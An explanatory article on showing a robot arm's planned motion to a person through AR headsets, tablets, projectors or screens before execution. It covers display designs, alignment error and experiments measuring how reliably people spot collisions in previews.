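# Previewing a robot's plan so that a person can correct it before the robot moves

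## What it means to check a robot's plan before it moves

Some robots show a person what they are about to do. This display, called a preview, can be a see-through copy of the robot's arm in augmented reality (AR, computer graphics laid over a person's view of the real scene), an animation on a screen, or a written list of steps. In a review, the person inspects the preview and then approves the plan, edits part of it, or vetoes it, which means rejecting it without saying what should replace it.

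Suppose someone asks a robot arm on a desk to put a mug of coffee on a shelf, and an open laptop lies between the mug and the shelf. The arm's motion planner, software that computes a movement from a start to a goal while avoiding known obstacles, finds a route that passes a hand's width above the keyboard. The route meets the planner's criteria because nothing collides. Most people would still prefer a route that doesn't pass over the laptop, and a preview lets them say so before the arm moves.

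In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) observed that most path planners focus on whether a path is feasible and free of obstacles, but that a household robot carrying a glass of water should also hold it upright and keep it away from electronics. Their software gives each object labels such as "liquid", "fragile" or "electronic", and it labels a laptop both "fragile" and "electronic". A planner without such labels can use only the laptop's shape. Engineers cannot write all the missing rules in advance because, as Jain and colleagues point out, what makes a path good depends on the user, the task and the surroundings.

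### The review loop

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lets a person wearing an AR headset preview and correct a two-armed robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The person moves a virtual gripper to where the real one should end up and says "plan". The motion planner computes a movement, which the headset shows over the real table as a trail of virtual arms. If the person says "move", the robot performs it. If they dislike the movement, they can ask for another plan with the same goal, or shift the goal and try again. Because the planner works partly at random, a second request will almost never return the same movement.

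If the person only rejects the mug's path over the laptop, the next path may go round the laptop or may cross it a little higher up, because the rejection doesn't tell the planner what was wrong. An edit gives the planner more information. The person might drag a waypoint, a point that the movement must pass through, to the far side of the screen. Or they might change the scene instead of the path. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset toolkit in which the user can create a virtual block, stretch it and place it anywhere, and the motion planner then treats the block as an obstacle. A tall block on top of the keyboard would keep the planner from routing the mug over the laptop. The user asks for a new plan, watches a virtual robot run through it, and presses a button to send it to the physical arm.

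The loop can repeat several times before the arm moves. It normally ends when the person explicitly approves the plan, though a designer can also have the robot start by itself unless someone vetoes the plan within a set time.

### What a plan contains

A plan has several levels, and the laptop problem shows up at only some of them.

The task steps are at the top. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer. Its steps are to grasp the handle, open the drawer, let go of the handle, pick up the cube, move it to the drawer and place it inside. Steps have preconditions (moving the cube into the drawer requires an open drawer and a cube in the gripper), and a task planner searches for a sequence that satisfies them. Programmers often supply the steps as primitives, which are ready-made actions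 such as "grasp" or "move to pose" that can be combined into longer plans. For the mug, the steps are to pick it up, carry it to the shelf and put it down. The laptop isn't on the list, so a person who reviewed only the list would have no reason to object.

The grasp comes next, meaning where the gripper closes on the mug and from which side. An end effector is the device at the end of a robot arm that does the work, such as a gripper or a welding gun. If the gripper's fingers hook over the rim, they may dip into the coffee. A grip from above may work at the desk but leave no room for the gripper when the robot places the mug beneath another shelf.

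ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines a pose in its draft robotics vocabulary as a position and an orientation, and a path as a route that connects an ordered set of poses. Orientation matters as much as position, because a robot that moves a mug of coffee through all the right positions but holds it at the wrong angle will spill the coffee.

A path still leaves out time, and a path that describes only the gripper also leaves out the rest of the arm. Joint motion, the lowest level, includes both. A trajectory gives the robot's planned positions over time, and to carry it out the robot needs a value for every joint. In *ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), a converter that prepares such trajectories for AR headsets, the files contain joint configurations, the time at which the arm should reach each one, sometimes the joint speeds, and a gripper channel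 with 0 for open and 1 for closed. For the mug, the gripper channel would go from open to closed and back to open.

Some errors are visible only when a preview shows the whole arm. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy simulated two robot arms repairing a satellite. When one joint in each arm was set to a badly chosen value, the elbows collided, even though the screwdriver stayed at the correct angle to its panel. Someone who saw only the screwdriver's route would have missed the collision.

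The levels also constrain one another. Mengers and colleagues explain that if the motion planner finds no feasible movement for a step, the system has to go back and revise the steps. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) surveys a field that solves the levels together because neither a search over discrete steps nor a search over continuous movements can handle the combined problem alone. A reviewer's small edit can therefore have large effects. For example, if the reviewer drags the waypoint behind the laptop, the arm may no longer be able to reach it with the same grasp.

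Some robots have no such plan. Under reactive control, a robot computes each action from its current state alone. The method Mengers and colleagues propose picks the next subgoal from the latest sensor readings, without searching over future trajectories. People can't preview a movement the robot hasn't computed yet, but an engineer can run the same controller in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings, and show them how the simulated robot moved.

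### What a preview is not

A preview shows a movement before the robot makes it, and the robot doesn't start that movement until the review is over. Several other safeguards look similar but lack one or both of these features.

Live signals come from a robot that is already moving. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how robots make their coming movements known. Many of the devices they describe give live signals, including a robotic forklift that projects its path into its surroundings, a coloured light strip that shows whether a robot is active, and a humanoid that glances at the object it is about to discuss or take. In 47 of the papers, the person is an observer who mostly watches but must be ready to step in. A person can also correct a moving robot by hand. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication*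 (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm carries a coffee mug down from a cabinet at a bad angle. The person pushes the arm as it moves, and the robot uses the push to work out how to do the rest of the task. This may be easier than editing a plan in a headset, but the mug has already travelled part of the bad path by the time the person pushes.

An emergency stop is cruder than a preview. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) describes it as a function that averts or reduces hazards, is triggered by a single human action, and overrides the machine's other functions. It halts the arm without indicating what was wrong, and may leave the coffee directly over the keyboard. It is still useful when there is a preview. Kim and colleagues wanted their operators to be able to stop the robot at any time during execution, whether or not they had previewed the plan.

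If a robot spills coffee on a laptop, an explanation afterward comes too late to prevent the damage. An engineer might still learn from a log that the camera never detected the screen, and use that to prevent the next spill.

A harder case is a delivery robot that projects its path onto the floor two seconds ahead while it drives. The projection is a live signal rather than a preview, because the robot does not wait for approval and two seconds is very little time for a review. Rosen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a displayed arm movement would hit some blocks. People were 7.4 seconds, or 38%, faster with a headset than with a monitor, which implies an average of about 12 seconds with the headset. A line on the floor is surely easier to read than an arm among blocks, so reviewing the delivery robot's path should take less time than that. Still, a person who sees the line heading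 for a child's foot will jump, shout or hit the stop button, and none of these is a review of the plan. The robot would be giving previews, however short, if it stopped at every corner, projected its next stretch of path and waited for a person to approve it.

### Where previews came from

The ghost arm predates the headsets that now display it and was first developed to deal with communication delays. Kim and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected signals to take 2 to 8 seconds to travel through relay satellites to a robot in low Earth orbit and back. Steering an arm by hand becomes difficult once the delay exceeds about one second. Operators coped by moving the arm a little, waiting to see what happened, and moving it again.

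In 1984 Noyes and Sheridan tried drawing a stick figure of the arm over the video picture. In *The phantom robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) replaced the stick figure with a realistic graphic of an industrial arm. This phantom moved immediately with the operator's hand, and the real arm followed after the delay. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the phantom improved performance significantly when the arm was moving freely and the delay was long. For general work in three dimensions, it seemed operators would need two camera views or a stereoscopic picture.

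By the definition above, the phantom robot was not a preview, because the command was already on its way to the real arm when the operator saw the phantom move. Kim and colleagues made the same distinction between "predictive" displays of this kind and "preview" displays. In their preview mode, the operator could rehearse a movement on the graphics without sending anything to the robot, record it and play it back, or watch a movement that engineers had planned earlier. The operator chose how to execute the movement only afterwards. For movements through free space, the system could send the stored motion. Where the arm had to touch something, Kim and colleagues thought manual control might be better, because nobody had measured the positions of the cameras and the worksite accurately enough. In *Advanced operator interface design with preview/predictive displays for ground-controlled space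 telerobotic servicing*, Kim, Schenker and colleagues (1993) used both kinds of display to operate an arm at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from California, with a delay of up to several seconds, and positioned a tool to within about 5 millimetres.

Previews have a different origin in industrial robotics. In off-line programming, an engineer writes the robot's program on a separate computer and can watch it run on a simulated model before loading it into the robot. This review can take place days before the robot moves. Kim and colleagues planned their satellite repair with a commercial package of this type, which showed colliding parts in red.

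Augmented reality (AR) showed the plan in a view of the place where the robot would carry it out. In *Evaluating the Augmented Reality Human-Robot Collaboration System* (2008), Green, Chase and colleagues had ten people guide a simulated mobile robot through a maze, with a delay as if the robot were far away. In one condition, participants laid out a route by speaking and pointing. They saw it as a line in a head-mounted display and could add or delete waypoints before the robot received any command to move. Participants reached more of the marked points this way than when they steered using the robot's camera, but they took longer. Their display had a webcam fixed to it and was connected to a laptop by a cable. Rosen and colleagues later used a self-contained headset, Microsoft's HoloLens, and ROS2MR now plays robot trajectories on the Meta Quest 3 and the Apple Vision Pro.

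### The argument for review

The case for showing a plan to a person before the robot moves rests on five premises.

1. **The plan can be shown.** The robot has worked out its movement in advance, and the preview includes the part that is wrong. For the mug, that means the path and the laptop together.
2. **People notice its errors.** The reviewer sees that the coffee will pass over the keyboard, and does not also reject every harmless plan.
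3. **The robot does what the preview showed.** If the picture has the mug going round the laptop, the real mug goes round the real laptop.
4. **Corrections reach the plan.** A dragged waypoint or an added obstacle changes the movement in the way the person meant, without putting a new fault somewhere else.
5. **The harm avoided exceeds the cost.** The occasional rescued laptop is worth more than the time people spend on all the reviews, most of which may concern plans that were fine.

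The argument needs all five premises. Review fails if the reviewer misses an error that the preview shows, or if the system loses the reviewer's edit. Partial failures also compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four premises holds for 90% of bad plans, independently of the others. Review then corrects 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the bad plans, and the benefit of those corrections has to outweigh the time spent reviewing every plan, good or bad.

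## How a planned path or grasp is drawn in the person's view

A motion planner outputs a table of joint angles and times. Before anyone can review the plan, software has to draw the arm from these numbers and align the drawing with the real desk. An error in either step can make a good plan look bad or, worse, hide the problems in a bad one.

### From joint angles to a ghost arm

ERUPT, Ngui and colleagues' headset toolkit, is a good example because it is open source and shares its main components with many other systems.

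Drawing the arm starts from a robot description file, which lists the arm's links and joints and the shape of each part. An importer loads the file into Unity, a game engine that draws everything the user sees in a Meta Quest 3 headset. Unity can then draw the arm in any pose, given one angle per joint.

The planning runs on a separate computer, in a free package called MoveIt. MoveIt keeps its own model of the robot and the obstacles around it, which has to match the scene in the headset. When the user moves, stretches or deletes a virtual object, a script sends the change to MoveIt, and another program sends changes back. The messages travel through ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System), a set of software libraries that robot programs use to exchange data. Adding a cube took 38 milliseconds on average, including the acknowledgement. Adding a mesh of 20,000 triangles took 1.7 seconds, and the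 headset's picture slowed to one frame a second at its worst. A plain box is therefore a better stand-in for the laptop than a detailed model.

Someone still has to put that box there. The Quest 3 can scan a room and fit boxes around the furniture, and ERUPT can pass these to MoveIt. The scan would probably produce a box for the desk but not for the laptop, and MoveIt avoids only the obstacles in its own model. Augmented reality helps because the wearer sees the real laptop whether or not the planner has a box for it. *Immersive Robot Programming Interface for Human-Guided Automation and Randomized Path Planning* (Malek, Danielson and Moreu, 2024) describes a similar system for the HoloLens. They involved a person partly because computer vision can miss obstacles that are inconspicuous or hidden behind something else.

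To request a plan in ERUPT, the user drags the virtual gripper to its goal, and the headset calculates joint angles that would put it there. The user then picks a planning method, sets a time limit and sends the request. MoveIt returns a trajectory or an error code. If it returns a trajectory, the headset shows a green arm at the start, an orange arm at the goal and a cyan arm moving between them. The user can walk round the desk to watch from other sides. The "Execute Trajectory" button then sends the plan to the robot's controller.

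ERUPT requires obstacles to stay still. The user can change the goal or the scene and plan again, but can't yet correct the trajectory itself. Ngui and colleagues haven't run a user study, so ERUPT is evidence that the pipeline works, but provides little evidence of how well people review plans with it.

ROS2MR, by Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues, sends the planned movement to the headset as a file instead of over a live connection. A student plans a movement in the software they already use, exports it as a file and uploads it to a website. The website converts the file, and the headset downloads the result and plays it on a virtual robot standing in the room. The student doesn't need a physical robot. They can't change the movement from the headset, so to correct it they have to go back to the planning software and export it again.

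The conversion can distort the plan. A headset needs 30 frames a second, and a trajectory may list only a few points, so the converter must fill in the rest. If the file includes joint speeds, the converter fits a smooth curve that matches both the positions and the speeds, and in tests the error was far below a thousandth of a degree. Without speeds, the converter draws straight lines between the joint angles. For an eight-second movement with only five points, the joint angles were off by 0.85 degrees (root mean square) and by 2.4 degrees at most. An error of 2.4 degrees at the shoulder of an arm stretched out to 85 cm would put the ghost gripper 3.6 cm from its planned position. With 401 points, the error was almost zero even without speeds.

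The gripper's timing is also inexact. A command to close at 0.51 seconds first appeared in the converted file at 0.533 seconds, the time of the next frame, and a very brief opening or closing between two frames can be lost. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues warn users not to treat the playback as equivalent to what the robot's controller will do.

### Lining up the ghost with the real arm

The planner gives positions relative to the robot's base. The headset measures positions from an origin of its own, which the HoloLens sets when the user starts the application. As Malek and colleagues explain, the system therefore needs an alignment step each time. For any point on the arm,

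position in headset coordinates = R × (position in robot coordinates) + t

where R is a rotation and t is a shift. Alignment means finding R and t.

People can align the virtual robot with the real one by eye. In *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, Schreiter, Tan and colleagues had users drag a virtual robot base onto the real one with hand gestures and press a virtual button when the two lined up. More often, the headset's cameras detect a printed marker. In ERUPT, the user puts the marker on a tabletop, and the software places the virtual robot's base there. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a QR code. *ETHOS* (2025), a system in which a robot arm supplies the touch for a virtual reality scene, uses a patterned board on the robot's stand. Its software averages the board's position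 over five seconds, excluding outliers, and stores the result.

An error in t moves the whole picture by the same amount. The effect of an error in R grows with distance. If the picture is turned by an angle a about some point, anything at a distance d from that point moves by about d × tan a. At 2 metres, 1 degree moves the ghost arm about 3.5 cm. Usually d is the distance from the marker, so putting the marker close to the work keeps the shift small. With a marker at the robot's base and the gripper 85 cm away, the same 1 degree moves the ghost gripper only 1.5 cm.

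An error of one degree is realistic. *Semi-Automatic Infrared Calibration for Augmented Reality Systems in Surgery* (2024) reports average errors of 2 mm and 1.1 degrees between a HoloLens 2 and the tracker of a surgical robot. Half a metre away, the 1.1-degree error shifts a point by about 1 cm, five times as much as the 2 mm error. *How Accurate is the Positioning in VR?* (2024) tested two Quest headsets mounted on a robot arm and found that calibration was off by 6 to 9 mm but only about 0.2 degrees. When the arm repeated a movement, the headsets' position readings typically differed by about 3 mm and at worst by 12 mm. In *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025), marker alignment left an average error of 5 mm over 20 attempts, with nothing moving.

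Human judgement adds some error too. Malek and colleagues asked users to place a virtual gripper exactly over a 3D-printed copy of the real one, then sent the robot there. The average miss was about 1 mm along each of the two axes they measured, but the standard deviation was about 5 mm. If the misses follow a bell curve, roughly one placement in 20 is off by more than 1 cm along a given axis. With all these errors combined, a ghost arm is probably unreliable for judging gaps smaller than a couple of centimetres.

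Suppose the ghost arm appears 3.5 cm too far from the laptop. If the real gripper is going to clip the edge of the screen by 1 cm, the preview will show it clearing the edge by 2.5 cm. A shift in the other direction would show a false collision, and the person would reject a good plan. The person would still easily see that the coffee will pass over the middle of the keyboard, because a laptop is about 30 cm wide and a 3.5 cm shift doesn't move the mug off it.

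A badly placed picture doesn't change where the robot goes unless the user makes an edit based on it, since the robot works in its own coordinates. If the user fits a virtual block round the laptop they see, the software converts the block's position with the same faulty R and t, so MoveIt gets an obstacle 3.5 cm away from the real laptop, which leaves one side of the laptop unprotected.

Before the movement starts, the person can check whether the ghost sits exactly on the real arm. A gap that widens from the base to the gripper suggests an angular error. Jiang and colleagues make this check easier by keeping a virtual copy of the arm synchronized with the real one. The check is worth repeating because alignment can drift. *End-to-End assessment of AR-assisted neurosurgery systems* (2023) describes virtual objects drifting as the HoloLens 2 lost track of its own position. To correct this,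 the software put the objects back each time the headset again detected a QR code fixed in the scene.

### What each display design leaves out

A looping animation, like ERUPT's cyan arm, shows the whole arm's shape and, if it plays at true speed, the timing of the motion. But it shows only one moment at a time, so a person watching the mug might miss the elbow swinging close to a lamp for half a second and have to catch it on the next loop.

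In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) drew the entire movement at once as a trail of ghost arms, shaded from light to dark blue by time. The person can check the mug first and the elbow afterwards. The trail doesn't show speed or the movement between copies. If an arm moves at half a metre a second and the display draws a copy every half second, the copies are 25 cm apart. A glass in one of these gaps could look safe, but the real arm would knock it over. Drawing more copies narrows the gaps but covers more of the scene.

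A line that follows only the end effector covers very little of the person's view, and it seems to be what people like best when a robot works by itself. In *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance* (Krishnan, Lin and Li, 2023), 18 people chose which graphics to lay over a video of a remote arm. When the robot did the whole task under supervision, 16 of them wanted to see its planned path. But such a line can't show an elbow collision like the one in Kim and colleagues' satellite repair, and the arm may not be able to follow it. Malek and colleagues' planner finds a route for the gripper before it works out the joints, and in one trial it offered the user four lines, one of which was clearly out of the arm's reach.

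The line's shape also matters. *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an iPad app with which people guide a virtual arm to produce training data for a real one. An early version joined the arm to its next position with a straight green line. Of the ten people who tried it, three said the line helped them understand where the arm was going, but three others wanted a more accurate one because the straight line didn't convey the arm's curved motion well. The line was still the favourite of the four displays they tried, with an average rank of 1.5. Wang and colleagues changed it to follow the true curve.

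Their virtual arm moved in nearly straight lines, so the mismatch was probably small, but it can be much larger. If an arm stretched out to 85 cm turns 60 degrees at its base, the gripper follows an arc whose midpoint is 0.85 × (1 − cos 30°) metres, or about 11 cm, from the straight line between the arc's ends. The straight line might pass in front of the laptop while the gripper carries the coffee over the keyboard.

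A plain line doesn't show how the gripper is turned or whether it is open. Jiang and colleagues instead draw one line for each fingertip. The lines grow darker towards later moments, and their spacing shows whether the gripper is open or closed. The display covers the next 1.5 seconds of a robot that is already moving, but a preview could use the same drawing. The two lines don't fully show the gripper's orientation, because the gripper can rotate about the line between its fingertips without moving either one. If the fingers hold the mug from both sides, this rotation pours out the coffee.

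The sparsest design shows only where the gripper will start and finish. A person can see from this that a mug is going to the wrong shelf, but not that the route passes over a laptop. The choice of symbol also matters. Schreiter and colleagues compared spheres, arrowheads and full copies of the tool with six participants. People found spheres easiest to understand but gave them the lowest safety rating, 2.5 out of 5. A sphere has no orientation, so it can't show a tilted tool. Full copies show the tilt, but participants complained that they hid the surroundings. Arrowheads came first overall because they showed which way the robot would go next. These rankings are tentative because the study was so small.

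The last design fills in all the space that the robot may occupy. In *Mind the ARm*, Gruenefeld, Prädel and colleagues (2020) compared such a volume with a path and a ghost arm while people did a small task in a workspace they shared with the robot. The study had 18 participants, according to *ReachVox* (2025). The volume required the least head turning and felt safest, and people could let the arm come closer before they moved away, without causing a shutdown. But they only needed to keep clear of the arm. A coloured cylinder doesn't show a reviewer whether the mug will stay upright, and one that is larger than necessary may cover the laptop even when the mug's actual route avoids it.

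For the mug, a line and an animation together would work better than any single design. The line makes the route over the keyboard easy to spot, and the animation shows how the mug tilts and the elbow moves. The final version of EVE combines the two and makes the arm in the replay partly transparent so that people can see what is behind it.

### Headset, tablet, projector or screen

The same ghost arm can look quite different on different devices.

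| Device | Depth | Hands | Ghost arm and real objects | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | A separate view for each eye, and the person can walk round | Free while watching | The ghost may show through objects that should hide it | One per headset |
| Tablet or phone | Flat picture, but the person can move the device | At least one holds the device | The ghost often covers the scene | A few, round one screen |
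| Projector | Marks lie on surfaces and have no height | Free | People and objects block the light | Everyone nearby, for flat marks |
| Flat screen | Flat picture, but a mouse can turn a virtual scene | Usually on a mouse | Correct for modelled objects, while unmodelled ones are missing | Everyone at the screen |

Headsets give the best sense of depth, but they don't hide the virtual arm when it goes behind a real object. The HoloLens in Rosen and colleagues' study drew the arm in front of a laptop's screen even when it was behind it, which makes it hard to judge whether the arm is behind the screen, in front of it or passing through it. That headset also had a small field of view for graphics, so a wearer standing close may not see the elbow and the gripper together.

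The HoloLens has see-through lenses, while the Quest 3 and the Apple Vision Pro show the room as video. According to *Geometry Aware Passthrough Mitigates Cybersickness* (2025), unprocessed camera video makes objects look larger and closer than they are, because the cameras are not where the eyes are. Software can correct for this using depth estimates, but these tend to be wrong at the edges of objects, where a reviewer looks for collisions. *Comparing Pass-Through Quality of Mixed Reality Devices* (2025) found the Vision Pro's video the best of three headsets and the Quest 3 adequate for moderate use.

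A tablet is cheaper and easier to pass round than a headset, but it makes depth harder to judge. Four of the ten people in Wang and colleagues' first study had trouble judging where the virtual arm was, and four complained that its body covered what they needed to see. Nothing happened when the arm went through a real object, because the iPad wasn't powerful enough to check for collisions against a map of the room. Wang and colleagues added a green line on the table under the gripper, matching its length and width, to act as a shadow. They also let users hide the arm and see only a cylinder at the gripper, green for open and red for closed. This clears the view but also hides the elbow. A shadow would help in headsets too, and *ARviz* (Hoang, Chan and colleagues, 2021) draws a grid on the floor for the same reason.

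Projectors put the plan directly on the work, where several people can see it at once. *Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier comparison in which people made fewer errors with projected instructions than with text or a monitor. A projector can't draw a line in mid-air, so the projection looks the same whether a mug will be 10 cm or 40 cm above the desk. The height hardly matters for the laptop, because the projected route would cross the keyboard and people are unlikely to want coffee there at any height. Rosen and colleagues list other drawbacks, including the need for controlled lighting. A projector can draw a picture that looks three-dimensional, but only from the right viewpoint, so several people can't see the effect at once.

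Designers can also combine devices. In *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025), 20 people programmed a robot to sand part of a chair. A projector drew the surface model on the chair, and the participants checked the robot's trajectory on a tablet before running it.

A person using a flat screen has to look away from the robot, and several of Rosen and colleagues' participants found it awkward to move round a virtual scene with a mouse. A flat screen is still a natural choice when the robot is in another building. If it shows only the computer's model, it also avoids the alignment problem, because the ghost arm and the modelled desk share one set of coordinates. But the preview then repeats any error in the model, so if the laptop is missing from the model, the reviewer sees the mug crossing an empty desk.

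### What a grasp preview has to add

Most of these displays show the gripper as a point or shape moving along a path. To review a grasp, the person also needs to see which object the robot has detected and where, which parts of it the fingers will touch, and which side the gripper will approach from.

The detected pose is the easiest to draw. *Projection Mapping Implementation* (2020) describes an earlier system that continuously projected the outline of a car door onto the real door, so that a factory worker could see how accurately the robot had located it. The projector also highlighted each part before the robot handled it. If the mug's outline had the handle on the wrong side, a person could see the detection error before the gripper closed on empty air. *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) applies AR to handovers between a robot and a person.

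An outline 2 cm to the left of the real mug could mean that the robot has misjudged the mug's position, or that the headset has drawn the outline in the wrong place. The ghost arm helps the person tell which. If the ghost sits exactly on the real arm but the outline misses the mug, the robot has probably misjudged the mug's position. If the ghost and the outline are both off in the same direction, the headset's alignment is probably wrong.

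People may not ask to see what the robot has detected. In Krishnan and colleagues' study, 14 of the 18 participants turned off the target marker when the robot worked by itself, and 15 turned off the obstacle markers, because they expected the robot to handle both. Five experienced operators recommended the same settings. Hiding the markers reduces clutter on the screen, but the person can no longer see what the robot has detected, and a path to the wrong mug looks much like a path to the right one. A designer could show the markers during the review and hide them once the robot starts.

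A headset overlay isn't precise enough to show where the fingers will touch an object. If a gripper opens to 10 cm and the mug is 8 cm wide, there is 1 cm to spare on each side, and error in aligning the overlay could take up most of that. It therefore makes sense for the person to check the grasp in two steps, first comparing the outline with the real mug in augmented reality, then looking at an enlarged virtual view in which the gripper and the detected mug share the same coordinates. This view can mark the contact points on the mug's surface, which the fingers would otherwise hide. It should also show how far the fingers close, which ROS2MR can't do because its gripper channel only distinguishes open from closed. Marked contacts wouldn't show whether the mug will slip, because predicting that requires a physics simulation.

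The approach direction matters most when other objects are close to the mug. A gripper that comes down from above may reach the mug cleanly, while one that slides in from the side knocks over a glass, even though the final grasp is the same. The display for Schreiter and colleagues' ultrasound robot drew the pose at contact, a planned pose 10 cm above it, and the straight path between them. The same drawing would suit the mug if the path showed the full width of the open gripper, because a thin line could clear the glass when the fingers would not.

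## How well people spot errors in a displayed motion

A reviewer may approve a plan that knocks over a glass even when the preview shows the full width of the open gripper and the glass beside the mug. Only a few experiments have measured how often people miss such errors. In the most careful one, people judged whether a robot arm would hit something, and they were right about three times in four with the best display.

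### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Reviewers can make a mistake by approving a bad plan or by flagging a good one. The hit rate is the share of bad plans that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good plans that they flag. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags every plan has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Accuracy, the share of all plans that the reviewer judges correctly, can mislead because it depends on how many of the plans are bad. Someone who approves every plan scores 50% if half the plans are bad, and 98% if only one in 50 is.

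Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into one measure called sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A reviewer who flags 80% of the bad plans and 20% of the good ones therefore has a d' of about 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A reviewer who guesses has a d' of 0, and one who flags 93% of the bad plans and 7% of the good ones has a d' of about 3.

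The formula assumes that each plan gives the reviewer a noisy impression of how bad it is. These impressions scatter in a bell curve around one value for good plans and around a higher value for bad plans. The distance between the two centres is d'. The reviewer flags any plan that looks worse than some threshold, and a lower threshold catches more bad plans but also flags more good ones.

A nervous reviewer with 95% hits and 48% false alarms has the same d' as a relaxed one with 50% hits and just under 5% false alarms. They are equally good at telling bad plans from good ones, but the nervous reviewer rejects plans on weaker evidence. If a manager tells reviewers to be more careful, they may only lower their threshold and reject more good plans. A better display should raise d'.

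### Judging whether an arm will hit something

Rosen and colleagues measured d' in their 2019 experiment. They recorded 14 movements of a two-armed Baxter robot over a table covered in blocks, arranged so that some hid others from any one viewpoint. The arm hit a block in seven of the movements. The 32 participants were all novices and didn't know this number. They judged the same 14 movements in three ways, in a new random order each time.

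In the condition without a preview, the arm moved and participants pressed a button to stop it if they thought it would hit a block, as a supervisor with an emergency stop would. In the other two conditions, the arm stayed still and participants viewed a preview on a monitor or in a headset until they answered. The monitor showed a 3D model of the robot, a trail of virtual arms along the planned path, and the blocks as a cloud of points from a depth camera near the robot. Participants changed the view with a keyboard and mouse. The headset drew the same trail over the real blocks, and participants walked round the table to see it from other sides.

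| Average result | Headset | Monitor | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Time per movement | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | Not comparable |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| Felt able to predict collisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

The headset raised accuracy by ten percentage points compared with the monitor, a relative gain of 15%. This amounts to about one and a half more correct answers out of 14. The headset also cut the average decision time by more than a third. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the difference in d'.

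The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm move, either in accuracy (p = 0.065) or in d' (p = 0.38). The accuracy result was close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a larger study might find a small benefit. On this evidence, a preview on a flat screen may do little to help people spot collisions.

In this experiment, d' runs from 0 for guessing to about 3 for a perfect score. The formula gives an infinite value for a perfect score, so Rosen and colleagues applied a standard adjustment, which limits d' to about 3 when there are only seven movements of each kind. The headset's d' of 1.79 is well above guessing and well below perfect. A reviewer with this sensitivity and no bias towards yes or no would catch 81% of the collisions and wrongly flag 19% of the safe movements. If the other three premises about previews, execution and corrections each held independently for 90%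 of bad plans, review would correct about 59% of those plans.

Accuracy with the headset varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. A person one standard deviation below the average got about 8 of the 14 movements right, while random guessing would average 7. A company that relies on a single reviewer might want to test that person first on motions with deliberate errors.

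A preview system shouldn't rely on the reviewer's confidence. In one study of 32 people, participants felt better able to predict collisions when they watched the real arm than when they used the monitor, but they were slightly less accurate. Neither difference was significant, but there is no sign that participants knew which of the two worked better for them. They did recognise the headset's advantage, as all 32 enjoyed it most and 30 preferred it for the task.

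### Why the headset did better

Many participants disliked the mouse controls, and about a third said they liked being able to walk round the robot. Walking also lets a person keep track of where things are, whereas with a mouse they have to interpret a new picture after each drag.

But the two displays also showed the blocks differently. Headset wearers saw the real blocks, while monitor users saw a scan from a single depth camera, which records only the surfaces that face it. The experimenters had deliberately placed some blocks behind others, so the monitor's disadvantage may come partly from an incomplete scan. A flat screen with a full model of every block might have performed closer to the headset, so the result applies best to workplaces where nobody has modelled everything on the table.

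Earlier research also gives reasons to be cautious about headsets in general. Rosen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tracing connections in a graph made a third as many errors with a stereoscopic, head-tracked display as with a flat one. In another, people moved through a virtual building faster with a headset but no more accurately. A review of comparisons up to 2009 found conflicting results, and the reviewers' own test of 3D navigation favoured the desktop on average. These studies used virtual reality displays, which lack one of augmented reality's main advantages because they hide the real scene.

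### How far the collision result carries

The condition without a preview always came first. Because all three conditions used the same 14 movements, participants had already watched the arm perform each one, at least in part, before they saw any preview. This practice may explain some of the headset's advantage over watching the arm. It also makes the monitor's result look worse, since even with this practice, participants did not do significantly better with the monitor than when watching the arm.

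The comparison between headset and monitor is more trustworthy because half the participants used the headset second and half used it third. The two groups had almost the same average accuracy, 67% and 68%, but these averages include all three conditions, so the groups could still have differed within one of them.

Watching a moving arm is also harder in one respect, because the participant has to press the button before the arm reaches the block, while a person with a preview can look for as long as they like. Rosen and colleagues therefore treated this condition as a less direct comparison. The comparison is still relevant to someone choosing between a preview and an emergency stop, because removing the time limit is part of a preview's purpose.

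Half the movements participants saw were bad. Bad plans are probably much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The participants also only had to judge whether the arm would touch a block, so they could ignore everything else, including the tilt of the gripper. A person reviewing a plan at home doesn't know whether the next error will be a collision, the wrong mug or a tilted mug.

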